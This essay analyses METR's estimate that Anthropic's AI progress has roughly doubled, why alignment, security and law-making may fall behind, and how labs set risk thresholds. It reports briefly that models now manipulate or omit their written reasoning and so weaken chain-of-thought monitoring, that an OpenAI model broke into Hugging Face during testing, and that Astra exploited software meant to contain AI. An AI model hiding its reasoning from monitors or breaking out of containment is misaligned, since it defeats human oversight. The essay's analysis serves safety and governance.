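Outsiders rarely see the data that would show whether a company's progress has sped up. In October, TIME's *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race* (Perrigo, 2026) described a report on how companies are trying to build self-improving AI. METR's assessment of Anthropic, published three weeks later, goes further by quantifying the pace of progress.

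The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment for eleven weeks between August and October 2026. They held about 15 interviews and examined test scores, computing use, staff numbers and AI usage, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models.

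METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. METR relied mainly on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, comparing its growth rate before and after October 2025. The last column below converts each result into baseline months per calendar year. The conversion is approximate because AI was already helping somewhat with research during METR's comparison period.

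| METR's analysis | Pace compared with March 2024 to October 2025 | Baseline months in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate, Anthropic's models | 1.9 times | 23 |
| 95% confidence interval for the main estimate | 1.5–2.8 times | 18–34 |
| Range across other reasonable ways of analysing the data | 1.1–2.9 times | 13–35 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times | 17 |

This range would run from barely noticeable to well past Anthropic's threshold. The figure across all developers is lower, which METR says may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to standard tests than other companies' models.

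The estimate also depends on whether unreleased models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that with public models alone, one could still argue that Mythos was a single jump in an otherwise unchanged trend. Including Anthropic's recent unreleased models makes that argument much harder to defend and raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

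Readers have to take much of this on trust, because outsiders can't check the strongest part of the case. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other AI developers move faster. The assessment is still much better evidence than a company's own press release, because METR could publish its main conclusions freely and say where redactions affected them.

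### What else could explain the faster pace

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident the trend's acceleration isn't explained by faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to build the models. METR tentatively guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025.

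More computing power for experiments also speeds up AI research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Greenblatt in which the speed of software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. Doubling that speed with labour alone would take about 3.5 times as much labour, since 3.5^0.55 is roughly 2. If computing power also doubles, doubling labour is enough. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers had become more productive would want to give them more computing power for their experiments. Once that growth in computing power is counted, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half.

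If the pace is 1.9 times what it was, it has risen by 90%, and METR's 80% would mean that AI contributed about 70 percentage points of that increase. If AI's share were below half, AI labour alone would have sped up progress by less than 45%. But a company might have bought the extra computing power only because AI had made it more useful. Forecasters could then count AI labour and computing power together, though deciding whether AI labour can accelerate progress on a fixed stock of chips requires separating them.

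Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, reasons that a doubling of the pace of research from extra labour, as in METR's result, rules out the strongest claims that computing power for experiments limits progress. He adds that such a bottleneck could still appear later. If computing power for experiments grew along with the labour, the doubling is weaker evidence than Davidson suggests.

Another explanation is a change in how companies train their models. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, that OpenAI's scores on the Epoch index started rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when companies began training reasoning models to work through a problem before answering. Coding agents were then too weak to be the cause. Anthropic's scores sped up similarly only in late 2025, so Anthropic may have got the same benefit a year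 later. Epoch AI also found that progress on several measures of capability sped up around the time reasoning models arrived, but cautions that the speed-up may not extend to work that is hard to check.

The late-training explanation fits the timing of the break well. It fits less well with METR's view that AI's share has grown since late 2025, but much of the evidence for that view is redacted. The explanations do make different predictions:

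| Possible cause | What would point to it |
|---|---|
| AI doing more of the research | The pace keeps rising as models improve, and falls when researchers lose access to the best ones |
| More computing power for experiments | Progress follows the number and size of experiments, and companies with equally good models but fewer chips gain much less |
| More staff | Progress rises with staff numbers even where people make little use of agents |
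| A new training method | The pace jumps once, when a company adopts the method, and then stays level |
| Tests that suit the newest models | Scores rise faster on familiar tests than on new or secret ones |

The most convincing evidence would come from taking the best models away from randomly chosen research teams for a few months and comparing their progress with that of other teams. Companies are unlikely to do this while they are racing each other. OpenAI came close by accident in August, when it restricted work with Astra for security reasons. It published where the computing power went instead, but not how much research its teams got done during the restriction.

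### What the companies have concluded

Anthropic's conclusion changed several times in three months. Its public risk report in August put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in a private version. The central estimate there was just below 2, which Anthropic thought more likely too high than too low, though it considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the threshold.

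On 1 September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 rated the risk from automated research as low. It said that the model was well below Anthropic's human researchers and that its effect on the pace of research was in line with existing trends. In early November, a stock-market filing said that Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold in its policy. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, compared METR's assessment with the policy's wording and concluded that Anthropic had already met the threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

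Anthropic still did not declare the threshold crossed when it released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, objected strongly because METR had published its estimate of 1.9 only days before. In a filing the next day, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold, and this is its most recent finding. METR's evidence makes the finding reasonable, because the confidence interval includes 2 and an expected doubling is enough under the policy.

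METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 before release and found it a substantial improvement over Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. METR thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research, but was uncertain about this.

OpenAI does not appear to have published a finding on self-improvement for its GPT-6 models. In its September account of research inside the company, OpenAI reports that it has achieved an "automated research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That sounds close to OpenAI's High threshold, but the system needs frequent intervention, while the strong mid-career engineer OpenAI uses as its benchmark would rarely need correcting partway through half a day's work. Nothing in the account suggests the fivefold speed-up that would meet OpenAI's Critical level.

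Google DeepMind does not appear to have published a finding for Gemini 4 either. METR's figure of 1.4 covers all developers together, so it can't show whether Google's own progress has become "substantially" faster.

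## How much time alignment, security and governance would lose

If AI capabilities improve faster and the work of guarding against them doesn't, each new model arrives with less protection around it. OpenAI's main reason for listing self-improvement depends on this argument, which has four premises:

1. AI capabilities improve several times faster than before.
2. Some protective work takes a fixed amount of calendar time, however much AI helps.
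3. Nobody starts that work early enough to make up the difference.
4. Developers keep building and using stronger models without waiting for it.

A developer that waits until its safeguards are ready loses months of progress but stays protected, and a legislature that acts years ahead does not have to catch up later.

The evidence that capabilities are speeding up is fairly good, since METR estimates that Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled. Nobody has shown a fivefold speed-up. But even a speed-up of a few months could produce a model before the safeguards it needs are finished.

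The harm comes from some things speeding up more than others. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, point out that if every process in history had run ten times faster, the same events would have happened sooner. If only technology had sped up, it would have been like living through the past century while awake for an hour and forty minutes a day. At ten times the speed, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

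### A worked example

Suppose a step in AI capability and its safeguards each take 12 months and start on the same day. If AI makes capability research five times faster, the capability step takes 2.4 months. If only half of the safety work speeds up as much, that half shrinks from six months to 1.2, while the other half still takes six. The safeguards are then ready after 7.2 months, which leaves the new capability without them for 4.8 months. If all the safety work sped up fivefold, there would be no gap.

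In general, the gap is T × h × (1 − 1/s), where T is how long the safeguards used to take, h is the share of the safety work that runs at a fixed pace, and s is the speed-up. For a 12-month task, this gives the following gaps in months.

| Fixed share of the safety work | Research twice as fast | Five times | Ten times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 25% | 1.5 | 2.4 | 2.7 |
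| 50% | 3.0 | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| 75% | 4.5 | 7.2 | 8.1 |

Once research is five times faster, the fixed share of the work affects the gap much more than any further speed-up. If half the work is fixed, going from five times faster to ten adds only 0.6 months to the gap. Raising the fixed share from 50% to 75% while research stays five times faster adds 2.4 months.

Measuring the gap in calendar months understates the problem, because capabilities keep improving during the gap. At five times the normal pace, 4.8 months bring 24 baseline months of progress, enough for two more capability steps. At double the pace, which is closer to what METR found, the three-month gap brings six baseline months of progress, or half a step.

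The delays can also build up. If one team prepares the safeguards for each step in turn, it finishes the fifth set after 36 months, but the fifth step arrives after 12. If separate teams work in parallel, each set is still 4.8 months late, so the safeguards stay two steps behind.

Some of the example's assumptions are pessimistic. The two halves of the safety work might run side by side, in which case the safeguards take six months and the gap is 3.6 months. If people can begin the fixed work 4.8 months before the capability work starts, the gap disappears. The gap therefore depends on the fixed work's share of the path to the finish date, which can be very different from its share of the total effort. A two-week wait for a signature delays the finish by two weeks if nothing else can happen meanwhile, even though signing takes a minute.

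The assumption that every step needs the same amount of safety work is optimistic. If the next step needs 18 months' worth instead of 12, a fivefold speed-up of all safety work still leaves a gap of 1.2 months (3.6 − 2.4). Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks something like this may happen. His view implies that alignment must do more than keep pace with capabilities, and in his essay *An Alien Mind* (6 September 2026) he warns that progress in alignment "may not sufficiently outstrip progress in general model intelligence".

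### Alignment research

Most of the daily work of alignment research is coding and running experiments, which AI already does well. The slower part is finding out whether a method has worked. Pachocki describes the central difficulty as generalisation, meaning whether a model will keep the values it learned in training in situations unlike those it was trained on. He says researchers have no satisfactory theory of this and probably won't get one soon without the help of more powerful AI. Developers therefore have to test each model, which limits how much alignment work they can do before it exists.

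A stronger model can also weaken a safeguard that used to work. OpenAI relies heavily on chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or other AI systems read the reasoning a model writes before it acts. The company tries not to reward or punish that reasoning in training, so that the model has no direct incentive to hide anything in it. Pachocki reports that OpenAI can rely on this method less and less because models now mix their reasoning with messages and tool use that OpenAI does have to supervise, have become better at manipulating their own reasoning, and can do much more without writing any reasoning down. He thinks these problems may be solvable, but expects confidence in monitoring to become an increasing bottleneck on AI progress in general.

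Outside review is slow too. METR's assessment of Anthropic took 11 weeks. At double the normal pace, a developer would make 22 weeks' worth of normal progress during such a review, and at five times the pace it would make more than a year's worth. AI could shorten the analysis, but METR would still have to get access to the evidence, question people and agree on what to publish.

A fixed share between a fifth and a half seems reasonable for alignment. It could be lower for a well-understood safeguard that only needs retesting, and higher when a test gives a surprising result that people have to understand before continuing.

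### Security against state-level theft

A company can speed up some of the work of protecting model weights from a foreign intelligence agency, because AI is good at finding software flaws and writing fixes. Pachocki says defenders now have a narrow window to secure critical systems with the best available models before attackers have equally good ones.

Other parts depend on buildings, hardware and people. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the research organisation RAND, sets out five levels of security, the highest meant to withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states. For that level, it suggests measures including completely isolated networks and special hardware that lets people use a model without being able to copy its weights. Someone has to design, manufacture and install that hardware. Companies also have to vet staff and persuade researchers to accept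 working conditions that slow them down, which is harder when rivals are moving quickly.

The fixed share of security work is probably between half and three quarters. Unlike model testing, much of this work only has to happen once, because an isolated data centre built for one model can protect the next. Suppose a full security programme would normally take three years and two thirds of that time is fixed. If the rest goes twice as fast, the programme takes 30 months. In that time, a developer moving at double the normal pace makes 60 months' worth of normal progress, compared with 36 if nothing had sped up. After that, the weights are secure and the problem is mostly over, unless AI-assisted attackers improve enough to defeat the new defences.

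### Law-making

The European Union's AI Act shows how long a large law can take. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared. It entered into force in August 2024, and its first duties for makers of general-purpose models applied from August 2025, 52 months after the proposal. If AI progressed at double its normal pace, a law that took as long would start to apply only after nearly nine years' worth of progress at the normal pace.

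Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, takes a similar view of the United States in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He writes that Congress can take several years to act and worries that even the recent early steps are at least a year behind the technology. But some laws pass much faster. California's SB 53, which requires large AI developers to disclose their safety practices, took about nine months in 2025 to go from introduction to signature. Lawmakers had already debated some of the issues over a more demanding bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024.

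Some of the delay comes from uncertainty about the risks rather than from procedure. Amodei says that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic preferred disclosure rules to stricter ones because nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take, and an early law might have missed the real dangers. This kind of waiting ends when people learn more about the technology, so faster AI progress would shorten it. But the time needed for hearings, votes, elections and company compliance doesn't depend on what AI can do.

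Small rules can delay decisions even in an emergency. During the Covid-19 pandemic, a key US meeting on authorising the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine was held almost a month after the company announced its final trial results. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that one cause may have been a rule requiring at least 15 days' public notice. AI can't shorten a notice period like this, so a legislature would have to change the rule, ideally before an emergency.

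Under ordinary procedures, perhaps three quarters to nine tenths of the time is fixed. The share would be much lower if a legislature had already given a regulator the power to act. The table applies these guesses to 12 months of work in each field.

| Field | What AI can speed up | What keeps its own pace | Guessed fixed share | Gap if research is twice as fast | Gap at five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
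| Alignment | Coding, experiments, repeat tests | Understanding surprising results, outside review | 20–50% | 1.2–3.0 months | 1.9–4.8 months |
| Security | Finding and fixing software flaws | Hardware, buildings, vetting | 50–75% | 3.0–4.5 months | 4.8–7.2 months |
| Law-making | Research, drafting, analysing comments | Debate, votes, notice periods, time to comply | 75–90% | 4.5–5.4 months | 7.2–8.6 months |

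These shares are rough judgements, and halving them all would halve the gaps. To say that there is no gap at all, the argument's opponents would have to defend a share of zero, which is much harder than defending a smaller share. They have a better chance of disputing the third and fourth premises. The fixed part of security and law is also the easiest to begin early, because governments and companies can construct secure buildings and give regulators legal powers before a particular model exists.

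### Risk per year and risk per step

The calculation so far includes only the danger of moving too fast, but staying at the present level of technology can also be dangerous. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* credits the philosopher Nick Bostrom with distinguishing state risks from step risks in his book *Superintelligence*. A state risk builds up the longer the world stays in some condition, such as being unable to deflect an asteroid. A step risk comes from moving to a new condition, for example by switching on a new kind of AI system.

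Moving faster reduces risks that build up over time, but not risks that come from each new step. If the world faces a 1% chance of disaster every year until a certain technology arrives, the total risk over ten years is about 9.6%. Getting the technology in five years cuts it to about 4.9%. If the danger comes instead from five steps with a 2% risk each, the total is about 9.6% whether they take five years or one. Speed raises that total only if hurrying makes each step more dangerous, for example because nobody had time to test the new system, and this is the case the lost-time argument is about.

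Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, use the distinction to argue that faster technological progress often lowers the total risk of existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss. In their simplest model, the chance of catastrophe in a given year depends only on the level of technology. The total risk is the danger at each level multiplied by the time spent there, added up over all levels. Faster progress shortens the time spent at each level, so it can't increase the total. A civilisation that faces a 1% annual risk for 30 years before it is safe has about a 26% chance of catastrophe. At twice the speed, it spends 15 years at risk and the chance falls to 14%. Stopping halfway would be the worst choice, because the annual risk would then continue for ever.

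Trammell and Aschenbrenner also favour speed because it makes people richer sooner. As people become richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so a sensible government spends more on safety. Annual risk may therefore rise and later fall as technology advances. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes an earlier version of their model, in which faster growth raises the risk each year but leaves fewer risky years before society is rich enough to change its priorities. In one of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulations, a sudden ten-year leap in technology raises the chance of long-run survival, initially 65%, by about 0.7 percentage points.

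These results are for "sector-neutral" acceleration, in which every kind of technology speeds up together, including vaccines and other defences. Automated AI research would probably speed up AI first. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example of what can then go wrong. They suppose that the annual risk at time *t* is *A* × (1 + *t*)⁻², where *A* is the level of technology and the second factor falls with calendar time as policies and protective tools improve.

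If technology grows as (1 + *t*)^0.5, the annual risk falls fast enough that its total over all future time is 2, which gives a survival chance of e⁻², or about 14%. If technology instead grows as (1 + *t*)^1.5, the annual risk falls so slowly that the total is infinite and the chance of survival is zero. The numbers are only illustrative, but they show the lost-time argument. Acceleration is fatal in this example because protection depends on calendar time and doesn't speed up with technology. People who cite the model as a general defence of faster AI research usually need the sector-neutral assumption, so it is worth checking whether they mention it.

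The same model can represent step risk. If doubling the pace of new technology multiplies the risk per year by 2^z, total risk changes by a factor of 2^(z − 1), because the steps take half as long. Total risk stays the same if z is 1, falls by about 29% if z is 0.5, and rises by about 41% if z is 1.5. A value above 1 means that running several experiments at once is more dangerous than running them one after another, perhaps because the same few people have to watch all of them. A value below 1 is plausible where one safety measure covers many experiments. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's example is testing waste water for new diseases, which costs the same however many laboratories are working.

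In the 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the safest growth rate is typically above zero and may easily be high. 2PML's *Strategy* (2026) quotes a passage in which they accept that this rate can still be finite, when faster experimentation raises risk more than proportionally. Their work is therefore a good argument against stopping technology altogether, but it doesn't show that doubling or quintupling the pace of AI alone is safe. Their assumption of sensible policy is also generous, since they cite Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who argue that governments spend far too little on preventing catastrophes even by conventional standards.

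*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) starts from a different assumption and reaches the opposite result. If advanced AI runs the economy and does nothing to reduce existential risk, faster growth raises the chance of extinction in any given period. The disagreement is largely about whether AI progress also helps protect against extinction, and the answer has to be built into an economic model as an assumption.

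Bostrom has given different weights to the two kinds of risk. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group discussion of his book, he judged the state risks of the world before advanced AI to be low compared with the step risk of building it, so he was wary of rapid progress in computer hardware. His *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) considers only people alive today, for whom ordinary death is a very large state risk. About 170,000 people die every day. If people now have 40 years left on average, and superintelligence would give them 1,400, then launching it immediately raises their life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below about 97%, the value of x at which (1 − x) × 1,400 = 40.

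The calculation leaves out future generations, so it is little help in deciding how much risk to accept on their behalf. Bostrom's results on timing are more useful here. A short wait is enough when safety improves very quickly, and there is usually little point in waiting when it hardly improves at all. The longest worthwhile delays come at rates of improvement in between. In many of the cases he considers, the best plan is to reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. The pause would give researchers time with a real system, and much of the testing has to happen then. This plan depends on a developer being willing and able to stop at the right moment, which is the fourth premise.

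The case for faster AI research is strongest when the main danger already exists and new technology will remove it, as it might for someone who expects nuclear war or a natural pandemic to be the biggest threat of the next 20 years. The case is much weaker if the biggest threat is the next few generations of AI systems, because each new generation brings danger that depends on how well people have prepared for it.

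### Whether AI could do the safety work

The best reply to the lost-time argument is that AI will speed up safety research too. AI companies have planned on this for years. In Filan's 2023 interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, Leike discussed the plan of the new OpenAI team he co-led to build a human-level automated alignment researcher, with a four-year deadline. OpenAI now has a broader target, an automated AI researcher by March 2028 that could choose its own research questions and carry out experiments with less human supervision. Fortune (2026) quotes the company as saying it is making "strong progress" towards this.

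The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *AI for AI safety* (2025) makes the general case by describing two feedback loops. In one, AI labour makes AI more capable. In the other, it improves people's ability to align AI systems, evaluate their risks and hold back when necessary. The hope is to keep the second loop ahead of the first, especially while AI systems can help a great deal with safety but can't yet overpower people. Faster research shortens this period. If it would last 12 months at the normal pace, it would last 2.4 months at five times that pace. A committee might meet only twice in that time, though automated researchers could do an enormous amount of work.

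Some evidence already supports the hopeful view. In Anthropic's experiment on supervising stronger models, agents did much better than the human researchers. Alignment research is also a kind of AI research, so a system that is good at one should be fairly good at the other. Pachocki notes that past progress in safety has been closely tied to general progress. Training models on human feedback was the key to early AI assistants, and chain-of-thought monitoring became possible only once models could reason in words. Without advances in capabilities, researchers might not have had either method.

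But AI may help more with making models capable than with making them safe. Pachocki says that current training methods improve easily measured abilities faster than ones that are hard to quantify. It is easier to check a new model's score on a coding test than its values in a situation nobody foresaw. METR, for example, found no use for the tests of AI ability that models designed. Designing good tests is a large part of safety work, so this result is more relevant to safety than a high score on engineering tasks.

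*Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of the growth model, cites a related argument from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about AI risk. He thinks work on unsafe AI is easier to divide among many researchers than work on safe AI. If so, a million automated researchers would speed up unsafe AI much more, even if a company split them equally between the two. The argument is plausible for deep theoretical problems that depend on one person's insight, but less convincing for today's alignment research, much of which consists of experiments that agents can run in parallel.

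Even perfect automated researchers couldn't close the gap in the worked example. If they instantly did the half of the safety work that AI can speed up, the fixed half would still take six months, while the capability would arrive after 2.4 months. The gap would shrink from 4.8 months to 3.6. To close it completely, AI would have to reduce the fixed share, perhaps by making outside reviews much shorter or giving regulators evidence they can trust without repeating the work.

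A large increase in the output of safety research does not solve the whole problem, because other necessary work can take longer. A company could run ten times as many alignment experiments and still be waiting for a secure data centre. This is easy to overlook, and people who do so usually claim that safety research has sped up by some factor without saying when the slowest necessary task will finish.

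MacAskill and Moorhouse also consider the more ambitious reply that people need to solve only alignment and can then leave everything else to an aligned superintelligence. They agree that this makes sense for some problems, such as finding new drugs, which an AI will soon do anyway. But other problems will arrive before superintelligence does. For instance, a small group could use less advanced AI to take over a government, and would then control whatever came next. Treaties also take years to negotiate, and voters and company boards will have chosen most of the people in charge during the crucial period before it begins.

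Some agreements become harder to reach with time. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of controlling all of it. They could therefore agree in advance to share the benefits of superintelligence. Once one of them has clearly won, it no longer has a reason to sign, so a superintelligent AI's help in drafting a treaty could come too late.

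Political leaders may also be slow to use good advice. Procurement rules can keep new AI systems out of government, and officials may distrust them or listen only to the recommendations they like. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore want governments to remove these obstacles early. If they are right, part of the fixed share depends on what governments choose to do, and a government that prepares well could lose much less time than the earlier estimates suggest.

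Pachocki thinks the strongest reason to keep training much smarter models quickly is defence, because the world will need powerful, aligned systems to protect infrastructure and stop rogue agents. He also wants OpenAI to direct automated research towards alignment. But he writes that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", and that he would combine safety research with coordinated slowdowns.

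Pachocki's conclusion carries some weight because he helps to run a company that is trying to automate AI research and would benefit from the opposite conclusion. He also admits that OpenAI directs its research towards self-improvement because he sees no other way to stay at the frontier, although he doesn't think researchers should collectively accelerate the field greatly. That is good evidence that developers won't wait. The essay is weaker evidence on how fast alignment could go, because it gives no figures for it.

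### If institutions also slow the effects

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan question whether protection has to keep up with capability at all. They accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on capability. A hospital, for example, takes time to reorganise after a better model comes out, and until it does, most of the possible benefits and many of the possible harms don't occur.

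Slow adoption can remove the gap entirely. In the worked example, the capability arrives after 2.4 months and the safeguards after 7.2. If organisations need another six months to put the capability to dangerous use, the danger begins after 8.4 months and the safeguards are ready in time. This is a strong objection for harms that come through ordinary adoption, such as widespread job losses or badly automated public services, because the slow institutions that delay protection would also delay the harm.

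Slow adoption of AI gives less protection against dangers that don't depend on society adopting anything. A spy who steals a model's weights or a criminal group with a few skilled members doesn't have to wait for hospitals or banks to start using AI. Developers are also the fastest adopters of their own models. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code, and the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face did so during testing, before any customer had used it. In such cases, the time between a new capability and possible harm can be close to zero, while completing a review, constructing a secure building and passing a law still take as long as before.

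## How much sooner other dangers would arrive

Faster AI research should bring forward any danger that depends mainly on how capable AI is. Anthropic relies on this reasoning when it warns that the other threats it lists could "develop very quickly". Google does too when it warns that a thief with enough computing power could use a stolen AI research model to reach "capabilities much more powerful than those in the other CCLs". Those other CCLs are Google's thresholds for dangers such as biological weapons and hacking.

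Neither company gives a figure or explains which dangers would speed up most. The claim that other dangers would arrive sooner is hard to dispute for a danger that depends only on a better model, but much weaker for one that also depends on a laboratory.

### A threshold two years away

Suppose that, at the normal pace of AI progress, models are 24 months away from being able to help an amateur make a dangerous pathogen. They would get there in 12 months at double that pace and in 4.8 months at five times that pace.

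Now suppose the developer tests its models every six months, starting today. At double the pace, the models make 12 baseline months of progress between tests, so they are halfway to the threshold at the next test. At five times the pace, they make 30 baseline months of progress between tests and cross the threshold about five weeks before the next one.

Developers can guard against this by setting an alarm some distance below the real threshold. In the worst case, a model falls just short of the alarm on the day of a test and isn't tested again for six months. If the safeguards then take three months to prepare, the alarm has to give nine calendar months of warning. The last column below converts that margin into growth in effective computing (computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms), using Anthropic's example of ninefold growth in a normal year.

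| Pace of AI progress | Time until the threshold | Progress between six-monthly tests | Margin the alarm needs | The same margin in effective computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 24 months | 6 baseline months | 9 baseline months | 5-fold |
| Double | 12 months | 12 baseline months | 18 baseline months | 27-fold |
| Five times | 4.8 months | 30 baseline months | 45 baseline months | about 3,800-fold |

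A margin of 45 baseline months would be useless in practice. Today's models would already trigger the alarm, and testers would have to recognise a danger in models thousands of times smaller than the ones that pose it. A developer moving that fast would have to test more often and prepare its safeguards in advance. With monthly tests and safeguards ready to switch on, the margin falls to five baseline months.

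### How developers set their tests and margins

Anthropic's first policy included a sixfold buffer in effective computing, about the same as the margin in the table's first row. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that its tests in one field had not been designed to establish that buffer and that its methods couldn't confidently predict how far a model was from a threshold, and it dropped the number. It had also finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months because frequent deadlines led to rushed work. The longer interval was a reasonable response to poor tests, but faster AI progress calls for shorter ones.

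The 2024 policy also required a new assessment whenever effective computing had grown fourfold, so faster progress would bring more frequent assessments. On Anthropic's example figures, they would be due about every 7.6 months at the normal pace and every six or seven weeks at five times that pace. The six-month limit, which covered improvements made after a model's main training, did not change with the pace of progress.

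Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months. It also promises a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, and within 30 days of deciding that a model used inside the company poses significantly greater risks from automated research or misalignment. Changes in the models trigger these extra analyses, which helps when progress is fast. But the 30 days start only once Anthropic has noticed the change, and if progress were five times faster than normal, that period would add another five months' worth of normal progress.

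Google allows for faster progress most directly. If progress makes the margin too small, it may move its alert thresholds as well as test more often. This is the right adjustment, but Google leaves it to its own judgement and doesn't say how large the margin is. It also ties its full assessments to external releases, with one before a new frontier model's first release and another before a later version's release if new abilities could undermine the earlier judgement that the risks were acceptable. During development, it runs lighter checks on some versions.

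A developer can also create a margin by acting before it is sure that a model has reached a threshold. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company concluded after a few days of testing Astra in early August that it could not rule out the Critical level for hacking. It tightened security at once and paused work that didn't meet the new standard. Anthropic did something similar for misalignment. By February 2026, it was finding it hard to rule out its old threshold for automated research with confidence, so it published a report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 even though it had concluded that the model was below the threshold.

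OpenAI released Astra less than four weeks after its first warning. The safeguards were ready by then partly because, as OpenAI reports, it had delayed parts of Astra's development and held back a large training run until 28 August. The early warning would have helped much less if OpenAI had kept training at full speed.

### The thresholds companies have already crossed

In May 2025, Anthropic switched on stronger safeguards against biological and chemical weapons when it released Claude Opus 4, because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached the relevant threshold. In June 2025, OpenAI published its preparations for the High level in biology, and in July it applied that level to its ChatGPT agent. OpenAI first treated a model as High in hacking in February 2026, and in September it designated Astra its first Critical model. In each case, the company was responding to evidence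 about a particular danger, not to a finding about automated research.

AI-assisted research probably did little to speed up the two companies' decisions about biology. Claude wrote very little of Anthropic's code until early 2025, and the faster pace that METR measured at Anthropic began around October 2025, after both companies had made those decisions.

The hacking decisions fit the claim better, since they came after AI progress had sped up. METR estimated that AI developers as a whole were progressing at 1.4 times the earlier pace. If OpenAI moved at that pace from October 2025 to August 2026, it made 14 months' worth of progress in ten months. At the earlier pace, it would have reached the same point about four months later, in December. AI assistance would account for only some of those four months, because METR attributes only part of the speedup to it.

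Four months is a rough guess, because METR's figure describes general capabilities and hacking may have improved faster. OpenAI has not said that AI-assisted research produced Astra's hacking ability. In August, it wrote only that "rapid progress in our internal research" had made its work on safeguards more urgent.

A danger can also arrive without automated research reaching its own threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rates Astra Critical in hacking and High in biology, but below High in AI self-improvement. One reason for the self-improvement rating was a test built from 41 real bugs in OpenAI's research experiments, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra scored 78%, clearly above its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but below the level OpenAI associates with High.

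Companies have noticed dangers in biology and hacking through tests specific to those fields, so the record gives little support to the idea that they need a threshold for automated research to do so. However, that success came while AI was progressing at perhaps one and a half to two times its earlier pace, and it is weak evidence about how well the tests would work at five times the earlier pace. OpenAI's hacking ratings went from the first High model to a possible Critical one in about six months. A developer that tested only twice a year could have found its models below High at one test and near Critical at the next.

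### Why biology may not keep up with hacking

The main objection to the multiplier claim is that progress in AI research may not carry over to weapons that need laboratories and materials. Astra's results are the best recent evidence for this objection. Astra is much better at hacking than GPT-5.6 Sol, but its scores for biological design hardly changed in two of the three tests below. OpenAI published all these results, and the security company Irregular ran the first test.

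| What the test measures | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra | Level that would suggest Critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking: challenges solved in real software and hardware, out of 226 | 34 | 86 | none given |
| Hacking: programs fully reverse-engineered within four attempts | 68.7% | 99.2% | none given |
| Hacking: flaws exploited in software of the kind used to contain AI systems, out of 22 | 1 | 10 | none given |
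| Biology: predicting how well variants of a gene-therapy virus assemble | 0.529 | 0.528 | 0.600 |
| Biology: predicting whether bat coronaviruses can enter the cells of various mammals | 0.43 | 0.42–0.45 | 0.75 |
| Biology: predicting how mutations change a human protein | 0.30 | 0.35–0.40 | 0.60 |

Hacking resembles the parts of AI research that AI already does well. A model can write code, run it and get the result within minutes, while a biologist has to wait for cells to grow. In one trial without expert guidance, Astra took 29 hours to break into a browser that lacked some of its normal protections, and another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official version.

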